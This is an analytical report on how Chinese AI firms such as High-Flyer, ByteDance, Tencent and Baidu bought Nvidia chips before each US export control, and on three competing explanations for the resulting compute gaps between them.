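# Nvidia chips bought ahead of US export controls and the compute gap between Chinese AI firms

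## The chips, the US rules and what counts as a stockpile

Since August 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to build and run large AI models. Chinese buyers most wanted chips from the American company Nvidia. The restrictions came in stages, and by the time each one took effect, some Chinese firms already owned many Nvidia chips while others owned few or none. Those purchases may explain why some Chinese AI firms have far more compute (processing capacity for training and running AI models) than others. Testing this requires knowing what each chip could do and when Chinese firms could last buy it legally.

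These are the main firms:

- ByteDance, the company behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok and the chatbot Doubao.
- Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models.
- Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games business.
- Baidu, the search engine company, developer of the Ernie models.
- High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades by algorithm, and DeepSeek, the AI company it set up in 2023.
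- 01.AI, a start-up that the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023.
- Moonshot AI, also founded in 2023, developer of the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, now trading as Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and develops the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up from 2021 with models for text, speech and video.

### Why a large model needs thousands of linked chips

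Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do many of those multiplications at once. Engineers measure its speed in TFLOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at about 989 TFLOPS on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At that speed, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a round figure chosen for illustration, would take one H100 about 96 years. Two thousand H100s would take about 18 days, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. McGuire puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

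Inference also needs many chips, but because of memory. A model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H20 chips running a model of this size can hold about 70 simultaneous requests with long prompts under one way of dividing the work, and about 644 under another. Even at the higher figure, a service with 100,000 such requests open at once would need roughly 2,500 chips.

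The chips must also exchange results constantly, and a slow link leaves their arithmetic units idle. Nvidia's chips exchange data over a connection called NVLink within a server and over a slower network between servers. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had altered to satisfy US rules. The H800's NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), compared with 900 GB/s for the H100, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). To work around the slower link, DeepSeek's engineers avoided using tensor parallelism during training, because it splits each layer of the model across several chips, which must then swap partial results at every layer. They also scheduled the remaining traffic to run while the chips were computing, and gave each server eight fast network cards. The slower link made training harder to engineer but did not reduce the chip's 16-bit arithmetic speed.

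### Why Chinese firms preferred Nvidia

Part of the answer is software, because developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA toolkit, and a firm that switches to another maker has to adapt and retest that code. Nvidia (2021) claimed in its A100 data sheet that its platform could speed up more than 2,000 applications, including every major deep learning framework. This is the company's own figure, but it gives an idea of how much existing code a buyer could use immediately.

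The alternatives to Nvidia were also weaker or unavailable. AMD, the other large American supplier, was ordered to stop sending its best AI chip to China at the same time as Nvidia received its order (McGregor 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*). Huawei was the strongest Chinese maker. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (SemiAnalysis) placed its Ascend 910B between the A100 and the H100 and said several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that its successor, the 910C, performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Supply was the bigger constraint. Most of the estimates McGuire collects put Chinese or Huawei output for 2025 at 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips, compared with four to five million from Nvidia. McGuire is arguing for keeping the export controls, and the Huawei figures are estimates, but there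 would still be a wide gap even if they were far off.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, lists the A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 and the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. At those prices, 10,000 H100s cost at least $250 million, excluding buildings and power.

### Five chips and their buying windows

A buying window is the period in which a chip could legally be sold to China before a rule ended those sales. Nvidia made three of the five chips below, the A800, H800 and H20, specifically for China, with capabilities reduced to stay within the US limits then in force.

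| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (TFLOPS) | H100 equivalents per chip | Chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Buying window for China, without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 600 | 2.0 | 2020 to 26 August 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 0.32 | 400 | 2.0 | Late 2022 to 23 October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 900 | 3.35 | None |
| H800 | 989 | 1 | 400 | 3.35 | Early 2023 to 23 October 2023 |
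| H20 | 148 | 0.15 | 900 | 4.0 | 2024 to 9 April 2025 |

The figures are for the server versions of each chip, with 80 gigabytes of memory (96 for the H20). Press reports give different figures for the A800's link. Nvidia's data sheet for the workstation version gives 400 GB/s. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a product guide to the server versions, gives the same number and describes the link as the only difference from the A100. The H800 and H20 figures come from engineers who work with the chips. DeepSeek's paper is the source for the H800's link, and *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on running large models, is the source for the H800's speed and the whole H20 row.

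Nvidia's H100 specifications list 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure in the table, but that rate applies only to models in which a fixed share of the numbers are zeros. The lower, "dense" rate is the usual one for comparing chips. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), a description of a research cluster, lists dense rates of 311.9 TFLOPS for the A100 and 989.4 for the H100.

A chip's H100 equivalent is its dense speed divided by the H100's, and it is the common unit for adding up fleets of different chips. Ten thousand A100s are about 3,200 H100 equivalents, ten thousand H800s are 10,000, and ten thousand H20s are about 1,500.

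The H100 equivalent measures only arithmetic, which makes it misleading for the H20. When a model writes an answer, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory at each step, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. The H20 has about 19 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100, and before it went on sale, SemiAnalysis expected it to run language models over 20 percent faster. According to Liu, the H20 is slow at reading the user's prompt, which is usually limited by arithmetic, but does well at writing the reply, which is usually limited by memory. *MegaScale-Infer* puts the price of an H20 at about a third of an H800's. For the same money, the H20 delivers less than half the arithmetic but more than three times the memory bandwidth. A firm with a large stock of H20s is therefore much better placed to serve users than its total in H100 equivalents suggests, but poorly placed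 to train a large model.

### The four restrictions

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Mejia reproduces the company's filing in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The requirement took effect immediately, but buyers learned of it five days later, when Nvidia disclosed it on 31 August. The government's stated reason was the risk of military use. McGregor reported that Chinese customers could seek licences, but that Nvidia had no assurance the government would grant any.

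The government softened the order within days. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022), Nvidia could keep supporting its US customers for the A100 until 1 March 2023, and could fulfil A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. The second permission covers the route the goods took but does not specify which buyers could receive them, so it is weak evidence that mainland firms could keep buying A100s for another year.

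The letter also covered future Nvidia chips, but only those that matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed. It did not cover a chip with the same peak performance but a slower link.

On **7 October 2022**, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, turned the order to one company into a general rule. In McGuire's summary, the rule banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as the A100. It kept the double test, with the link threshold at 600 GB/s, the A100's speed. The chip provisions took effect on 21 October, which nominally gave buyers two weeks' notice, but the August letter already covered the A100.

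Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800, both with 400 GB/s links. This opened a second buying window, which offered faster arithmetic than the first. The H800 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, about three times that of the A100, which US rules had just blocked Chinese firms from buying.

On 17 October 2023, BIS closed that gap by dropping link speed as a condition. The new measure, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The limit for data centre chips was 4,800, according to the filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. The A800 scores 4,992 (312 × 16), and the H800 scores more than 15,800.

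Buyers were supposed to have 30 days before the rule took effect, but they got only six. On 23 October, the US government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S (a smaller data centre chip), 24 days early according to TechNode (2023). Nvidia had been trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the original mid-November date, Lim (2023) reported in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

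Nvidia again had a successor ready, the H20. It scores 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the rule began. The rule also limited performance per unit of chip area, and SemiAnalysis judged that Nvidia had placed its new chips right at the limit on both measures.

On **9 April 2025**, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence too. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covers any chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they take delivery. The government's stated concern was use in a supercomputer. Unlike earlier rules, which targeted arithmetic speed, this one targeted the bandwidth that made the H20 good at inference. Buyers had no notice. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025)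 reported H20 sales made before the requirement and a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship.

In December 2025 the US government announced that it would loosen its export controls by allowing sales of the H200 to China. According to McGuire's comparison, the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20.

Buyers of Nvidia's best chips had no usable notice in August 2022, six days in October 2023 and none in April 2025. A firm that ordered only after an announcement could hardly have received many chips in time. Large holdings had to come from earlier orders, whether the buyer foresaw a restriction or wanted the chips anyway.

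### Stockpiles, orders and deliveries

A stockpile differs from ordinary purchasing in that the buyer acquires more chips than it currently needs because it expects supply to be cut. Orders are the chips buyers requested, and deliveries are the chips they received before the deadline.

Suppose a firm needs 2,000 chips for this year's work but orders 10,000 because it expects a new export rule. By the day the rule takes effect, 6,000 have arrived, and the seller cancels the rest. The firm's stockpile is 4,000 chips, the number delivered minus the number it needs this year. A newspaper could accurately report an order for 10,000 chips, but a reader who took that figure for the firm's holdings would overestimate them by two thirds.

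The stockpile is the hardest of the three numbers to establish, because outsiders rarely know how many chips a firm needed. A company whose models are growing quickly may put all 6,000 chips to work within weeks and then look like an ordinary customer that happened to buy at a good time. Its motive doesn't change its advantage over a latecomer, a firm that held no large stock of Nvidia chips when the window closed, because the compute it had afterwards depends on how many chips were delivered.

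A firm's compute also includes chips that it rents from another company and uses remotely, in China or abroad. McGuire noted after the December 2025 announcement that US controls let Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the cloud while barring them from owning and operating the same chips. A latecomer with no stock of its own could therefore still train on hardware it could not legally buy.

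## Three explanations for the compute gap between Chinese AI firms

Analysts and company managers have offered three explanations for the gap. The early-stock view is that a few firms bought Nvidia chips while they could and the rest could not buy them later, so the gap lasted. The continuing-access view is that any stock runs out, so the firms that can keep buying or renting chips take the lead. The rule-design view is that the US government drew its rules so loosely that good chips stayed on legal sale for months, and any rich firm could buy them without much foresight.

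Most people who hold these views were writing about DeepSeek or US-China competition. Few set out to explain why one Chinese firm has more compute than another, so a full version of each argument has to combine several sources.

### The early-stock view

The argument has four steps:

1. A few firms received large numbers of Nvidia chips before a deadline.
2. After the deadline, other firms could not get comparable chips in comparable numbers, even if they had the money.
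3. The early buyers kept most of their chips for their own models, so latecomers could not simply rent them.
4. The chips stayed useful long enough to give their owners a lasting lead.

The best-known case is High-Flyer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the fund invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restriction, and that this "paid off". Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that only four other Chinese companies, all large technology groups, had that many by mid-2022.

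An early chip purchase can matter years later because spare chips let a firm run experiments, and its engineers keep what they learn after the chips are out of date. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, compares training a model to a chemical experiment in which a lab tries many mixtures and discards most of them. DeepSeek's published figure for its V3 model leaves out the discarded attempts. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 H800s that the South China Morning Post reported, but CSIS points out that hundreds of experiments came first. Lin and Heim suggest that DeepSeek's efficiency may come from its access to compute before the controls. NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), a University of Virginia paper, also points to High-Flyer's early purchase and calls claims that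 DeepSeek worked with limited hardware overblown.

Know-how is a good explanation for a lead in models, but it does not add compute. An early stock of chips can explain a compute gap several years later only if the old chips still make up much of a firm's fleet, or if success with them brought in the money and contacts to get new ones.

Executives at two companies with large chip stockpiles have made parts of the same argument. In Baidu's *BIDU Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive Robin Li predicted that only a few foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other firms build products) would survive in China. Li's reasons included the scarcity of good chips, along with data, talent and upfront cost. Li said customers who still wanted to train their own models would be held back by the export restrictions and would turn to models like Baidu's Ernie. Li had an obvious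 interest in telling investors this. Bloomberg (2023) reported that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said in the same month that Tencent had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China because it was the first to order H800s.

Lau also gave evidence for the third step, saying that the ban affected Tencent's ability to resell chips through its cloud service. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, described the same problem on a podcast in April 2024 (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). In November 2025, Tencent was still putting its own needs ahead of its cloud customers' (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*). However, Li told investors that some of Baidu's competitors had invested in start-ups and in effect sold them computing power. Some latecomers could therefore get compute from an early buyer, at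 least if that buyer was also their shareholder.

Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the bank Maybank, comes closest to applying the view to the whole field. In November 2026, after new US limits on renting chips abroad, Ho said that early investment in domestic data centres and hardware left Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba best placed. Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). "Early investment" covers more than Nvidia chips bought before a deadline, so Ho's ranking only partly supports the view.

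### The continuing-access view

No analyst cited for this view states all of it. Its premises come from company managers, estimates of how many chips reached China after the deadlines, and press reports about firms that rent computing power.

This explanation assumes that a stockpile helps a firm only for a limited time. Li said Baidu's reserve would let it keep improving Ernie for another year or two. Kai-Fu Lee said 01.AI's chips would last 18 months, and Lau said Tencent had enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model, Bloomberg reported. All three were reassuring an audience, so they had little reason to understate how long their chips would last. If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, the rate McGuire gives, a fleet with ten times the compute needed for today's largest run would be too small for the largest run in about 19 months.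 A firm that trains smaller models could rely on its stockpile for longer.

The next premise is that chips kept arriving after the deadlines. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, the research group where Blablová and Rahman worked, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's compute. Chinese firms also rent compute abroad. Kok and colleagues reported a 2026 estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI compute. The smuggled and rented shares refer to different dates and totals, so they can't be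 added together. But even if both estimates are well off, Chinese firms got a lot of compute in ways that did not depend on buying before a deadline.

If so, the firms with the largest budgets and the best contacts should pull ahead year after year. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one anonymous source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Two sources said that Alibaba's planned overseas spending was even higher. Both companies were already revising these plans.

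Renting also gives newer firms access to Nvidia chips. Moonshot was founded after export controls cut off A100 sales to China, but *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing its Kimi K3 model. This dependence is also a weakness. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips.

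DeepSeek fits the early-stock view poorly. It started with High-Flyer's A100s but needed more chips to compete with OpenAI and Meta, according to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that it had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, or 20,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 3,200 for the original A100s. On these estimates, the A100s made up about a seventh of the total, even before counting any H20s. However, the H800s complicate this comparison because they too must have been bought before export controls cut off the supply. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a later shortage in which DeepSeek tried Chinese chips for its next flagship, found the results too poor and turned to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for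 some of the training.

A firm with money may still lack access to chips. CSIS quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments. The strongest version of the view therefore puts access first, since money helps a firm to the extent that someone is able and willing to sell or rent it chips.

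### The rule-design view

Allen's CSIS paper gives the fullest account. US officials who wrote the October 2022 rule expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. They knew Nvidia might design a new chip for China that passed one of the rule's two tests, but assumed this would take years. They had missed that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Each chip contains spare circuits and tiny electrical fuses that Nvidia can blow to switch off a defective part. Nvidia made the A800 by using these fuses to slow the A100's link to other chips. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

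Former officials told CSIS that the US government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it closed the loophole. Nvidia's reported sales to China in the year to October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, although this includes chips that few buyers use for AI. Allen also cites reporting that the A800 and H800 were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling. *The Rise of DeepSeek* (Heim, 2025) dates the first real restrictions on AI chips to October 2023.

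The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, made the same argument about the H20 shortly before the April 2025 restriction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were then awaiting delivery of more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP argued that the rules had not kept up with the technology. Developers had begun using inference to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a chip good at inference now helped build models as well as run them.

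IFP also reports that Huawei stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, before a US ban took effect in December 2024. This took no special foresight, because news of the planned ban had leaked nearly six months earlier.

The export rules alone cannot explain the gap between Chinese firms, because the same rules applied to ByteDance and to the smallest start-up. This explanation works only if firms also differed in how much they could spend while a chip was on sale, or in whether they existed then. Allen and IFP did not need to assume such differences, because they were explaining how China as a whole got good chips and arguing for stricter controls.

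It is also doubtful that every firm with enough money could buy chips. CSIS and IFP both stress that Nvidia could not make enough to meet worldwide demand, so a Chinese firm could have the money and the legal right to buy and still have to wait. Lau's remark that Tencent ordered H800s first suggests that a place in the queue was valuable. But Bloomberg reported that a Morningstar analyst who had met with Kuaishou, a short-video company, wrote in September 2023 that it had stockpiled 10,000 A800s. A purchase that large by a firm outside the leading group of model developers would be expected if any firm with enough money could buy.

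### Where the views agree and where they part

The three views are largely compatible. Patel and colleagues accept part of each. They write that High-Flyer benefited from buying early, that the fund kept adding chips, and that the lag in export controls is "the key" to how DeepSeek got such a large cluster. The rules determined when a chip was on sale, foresight and money determined who bought it, and later supply determined whether the buyers stayed ahead. How much each factor contributed is still disputed.

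If the US government had blocked the A800 and H800 in October 2022, DeepSeek would have had a harder time training V3, as RAND argues. But the few firms that already owned A100s would probably have been further ahead of their Chinese rivals, who would have had nothing comparable to buy. The looser rules that allowed these chips helped Chinese firms as a group but reduced the advantage of having bought chips before October 2022.

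Four questions of fact separate the views. The table gives the answer to expect if each one is the main explanation.

| Question | Early stock | Continuing access | Rule design |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much arrived before each deadline? | A few firms received most of the chips, and these deliveries were large compared with their later supply | Deliveries before the deadlines were small compared with what the same firms bought or rented afterwards | Deliveries rose once each reduced chip went on sale and reached many rich firms |
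| Why did firms buy early? | They foresaw a restriction, or saw the value of large models before others did | They had large budgets and current needs, and would have bought anyway | The chips were legal and available, and any warning signs were public |
| How long did a stock stay useful? | Several years, or long enough to win the money for new chips | One or two years without fresh supply | Long enough to reach the next legal chip |
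| What happened to latecomers? | They stayed behind, even with good funding | They caught up if they could buy or rent, and slipped back if they lost access | They caught up while a good chip was on sale and fell back when a rule left no substitute |

Evidence on the largest companies often won't distinguish between the explanations in the first two columns. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba bought early, but they also have large revenues from other businesses, so both explanations lead to the ranking that Ho gave. Firms where early buying and wealth do not go together are more informative. 01.AI had an 18-month supply of chips in 2023 but no established business to pay for the next batch, while Moonshot came too late to buy A100s and later rented compute. 01.AI should have kept its lead over start-ups without a stockpile if early buying explains the gap, whereas Moonshot should have overtaken it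 if continuing access does.

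## Purchases before the October 2022 and October 2023 rules

The early-stock view is right only if a few firms received far more Nvidia chips before a deadline than their rivals could get afterwards. Only one purchase before the 2022 deadline, High-Flyer's, is well documented, and the figures for other firms are rough guesses. The press followed the 2023 orders almost month by month, but most of its figures count chips ordered, many of which the US government stopped before they shipped.

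### The end of A100 sales in August 2022

Chinese firms had no chance to rush A100 purchases before the October 2022 rule, because the August letter had already restricted sales without notice.

On 24 August, two days before the letter, Nvidia gave investors a forecast for the August-to-October quarter that included about $400 million in potential sales to China that the new licence requirement might affect, according to the filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The figure is an estimate of one quarter's future sales, not a count of deliveries or the full backlog of orders. At $10,000 to $15,000 per A100, $400 million would buy roughly 27,000 to 40,000 chips, or fewer if customers were buying complete servers.

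The temporary permissions that followed did not let Nvidia resume unrestricted sales to China. According to the filing reproduced in PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*, the government allowed the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100, in addition to the support for US customers and the Hong Kong shipments already described. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN interpreted the dates in the filing as a grace period in which Chinese companies could buy A100s until March 2023 and H100s until September 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reportedly Asks TSMC to Rush Lucrative GPU Orders* relayed. But Sriram reported that Nvidia's spokesperson had already told Reuters that Chinese customers still needed US licences. The Hong Kong permission therefore most likely covered goods passing through the city to customers elsewhere.

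UDN also reported the closest thing to a last-minute rush, an urgent order from Nvidia to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. TechNode's *Nvidia sends urgent orders to TSMC for banned GPU* (2022) gave the size as 5,000 units, with the first deliveries at the end of October. SemiMedia's *Nvidia is said to have placed an urgent order with TSMC* (2022) added that the order brought forward production planned for 2023. Nvidia and TSMC declined to comment to UDN, and it isn't clear what a "unit" was. TSMC's customers normally order silicon wafers, each of which yields dozens of chips this size. The first chips would have arrived after the general rule took effect on 21 October. If the order was real, Nvidia could still have sold the silicon in China as A800s, since an A800 is an A100 with a slower link to other chips.

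Nvidia's results show no sign of a rush either. Its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* reports data centre revenue of $3.83 billion for the quarter to 30 October 2022, only 1 percent more than in the previous quarter, and cites "softness in China" as a drag on growth. It also reports a $702 million charge for inventory and purchase commitments that exceeded expected sales, largely because of lower data centre demand in China. The ban explains part of this, since Nvidia could no longer sell A100s there, but Nvidia wrote that sales of other products in China had largely offset the lost revenue. On the earnings call (*NVDA 3Q23 transcript*), management described Chinese demand more broadly as soft and expected it to stay that way for another quarter.

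Firms could still have stockpiled chips before the letter, and those that stocked up in the spring would have bought less in the autumn. Chen (2023) wrote in *The AI Lockout*, an article for the business magazine The Wire China, that companies and local governments had been stockpiling A100s before the ban. Chen named no buyers and gave no quantities, so the stockpiling could have been anything from a handful of modest purchases to a national effort.

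### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

High-Flyer is the only buyer that has described a large A100 purchase in detail. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 with about 1,250 servers of eight A100s each, or about 10,000 chips. High-Flyer was running these chips, so the figure counts chips delivered, not just ordered.

The accounts disagree on when High-Flyer bought its A100s. NSDPI (2025) gives 2020, Patel and colleagues give 2021, and CSIS, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. The best-supported date is 2021. DeepSeek's engineers say the cluster was built that year, as does High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves. The CSIS account is consistent with 2021 because it gives only a latest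 possible date. An order in 2020 with delivery in 2021 would reconcile all the accounts, although Liang's interviewer described High-Flyer as one of the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to get an A100, in 2021, and Liang did not object. On any of these dates, High-Flyer bought the chips before the August 2022 letter.

The sources agree more closely on cost. According to the interview, an earlier cluster of 1,100 chips cost about 200 million yuan and Fire-Flyer 2 cost 1 billion. The total matches the 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) that CSIS reports for High-Flyer's two data centres.

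High-Flyer built the cluster with the cheaper plug-in version of the A100, with 40 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and initially left out the fast NVLink connections between chips. In the engineers' tests, each chip reached about 83 percent of the speed of an A100 in Nvidia's own DGX servers, so 10,000 of them were equivalent to about 8,300 A100s in DGX servers, or roughly 2,700 H100s. The cluster cost about half as much as one built from DGX servers.

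The design also suggests that High-Flyer bought the chips for general deep learning research. An and colleagues explain that many popular models needed little memory when the firm built the cluster, so the cheaper cards were sufficient. After large language models arrived, the firm added NVLink connections to adapt the cluster to them.

Liang attributes the purchase to curiosity. He told Waves that researchers who have done small experiments always want to do larger ones, and that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had made it clear that progress would need a lot of compute. He said a few cards would have been enough for trading alone, and compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025) recounts a similar description of Liang before the purchase, which a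 business partner later gave the *Financial Times*. Liang talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models but could not explain what it was for, and the partner thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it.

Liang gave the interview in May 2023, when DeepSeek was recruiting and buying 10,000 A100s looked like an excellent decision, so he probably tidied the story somewhat. Even so, neither he nor the partner mentions export controls. When the interviewer asked about a stockpile, Liang said the number of cards had grown gradually, from one to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. If that is right, High-Flyer did not buy its A100s because supply might be cut, though they gave the firm the same advantage as chips stockpiled for that reason.

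### How many A100s China held

Yin Qi, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Megvii, told an interviewer in late March 2023 that China had only about 40,000 A100s, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Charge Part 3* (2023). The Waves interview cites a spring 2023 estimate from Caijing Eleven that at most five Chinese companies, including High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 GPUs. CSIS gives the same count for mid-2022, stating that only four other companies held as many as High-Flyer, and this may well come from the same reporting.

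The estimates conflict if all these chips were A100s, because five firms with more than 10,000 each would hold over 50,000. Even four such firms would use up Yin's total, leaving none for universities, local governments and smaller companies. The estimates are compatible if the five-firm count includes other chips, and Caijing Eleven's figure was for GPUs in general. Alibaba, for example, could have passed 10,000 without any A100s. A source at its cloud business said it had bought at least tens of thousands of GPUs in 2018 and 2019, including the older V100 and T4 models, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance and Alibaba Place Massive GPU Orders with NVIDIA*.

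Yin's estimate is also probably too low. Nvidia had expected to sell China up to 40,000 A100s' worth of restricted products in a single quarter, and the A100 had been on the market for over two years. Yin ran a company that needed chips and was describing a shortage. His figure is best treated as a rough guess that the total was in the tens of thousands.

Even if the total were twice as high, High-Flyer would have owned an eighth of the country's A100s, an exceptional share for a hedge fund. But 40,000 A100s are equivalent to only about 12,800 H100s, and 80,000 to about 25,600. A firm that could buy newer chips in 2023 therefore did not need an enormous purchase to catch up with the owners of A100s.

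### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, a month after the first rules and the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and started producing the H800 in March 2023. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported in June 2023 that the big internet companies with cloud businesses had all placed large orders after the Spring Festival in late January.

LatePost reported that ByteDance had ordered over $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs since the start of the year, close to what Nvidia had sold to all commercial customers in China in 2022. A source close to Nvidia put the total at 100,000 A100 and H800 cards, delivered and pending, according to Pandaily. Another cloud company, which LatePost did not name, had ordered at least 1 billion yuan's worth (about $140 million), TechNode reported.

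ByteDance's reported 100,000 cards and $1 billion are hard to reconcile with the description of the cards as A100s and H800s. The two figures imply $10,000 per card, which was Pandaily's list price for an A100. An H800 cost only slightly less than an H100, which Pandaily put at $36,000, so even 20,000 H800s would have added several hundred million dollars. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) described the A100s as orders from before August 2022. If so, the 100,000 cards would include some that ByteDance had not ordered in 2023, and ByteDance alone might have had more A100s than Yin thought existed in China. A simpler explanation is that many of the "A100s" may have been A800s, which had the same arithmetic speed and were the version Nvidia could still legally sell.

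All these orders came before the first specific public warning, a late-June *Wall Street Journal* report that the US government was considering barring unlicensed sales of even the A800, perhaps as early as July. Prices then rose, according to *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (Li, 2023). In the first half of July, a dealer was asking just over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) per A800 for bulk orders and at least 110,000 for smaller ones. The dealer said prices had risen by 20 to 30 percent in about a week because "everyone is reluctant to sell". By late July, distributors were reportedly charging 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for A800s and H800s, and up to 500,000 in some cases.

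The late July prices cover two chips of very different value, so comparing them with the dealer's A800 price doesn't show how much prices rose. They are also resale prices. ByteDance and Alibaba mainly negotiated directly with Nvidia for volume discounts, and the firms that paid the higher prices were mostly those without that relationship.

In August the *Financial Times* reported, according to a summary by Data Center Dynamics, that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had together ordered $1 billion of chips for delivery in 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion for 2024. ByteDance already had at least 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and had ordered nearly 70,000 A800s, worth about $700 million, for 2024. By then fear of new restrictions was an explicit motive, along with the race to build language models.

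The August report probably covers many of the orders that LatePost had described in June, so adding the two together would count ByteDance's chips twice. If ByteDance had 70,000 cards on order for 2024 at $700 million and 30,000 for 2023 at the same price per card, the total would match the June report's 100,000 cards and $1 billion. No source confirms this split, but it would explain how ByteDance alone could have ordered $1 billion by June when all four companies together expected only $1 billion of deliveries in 2023.

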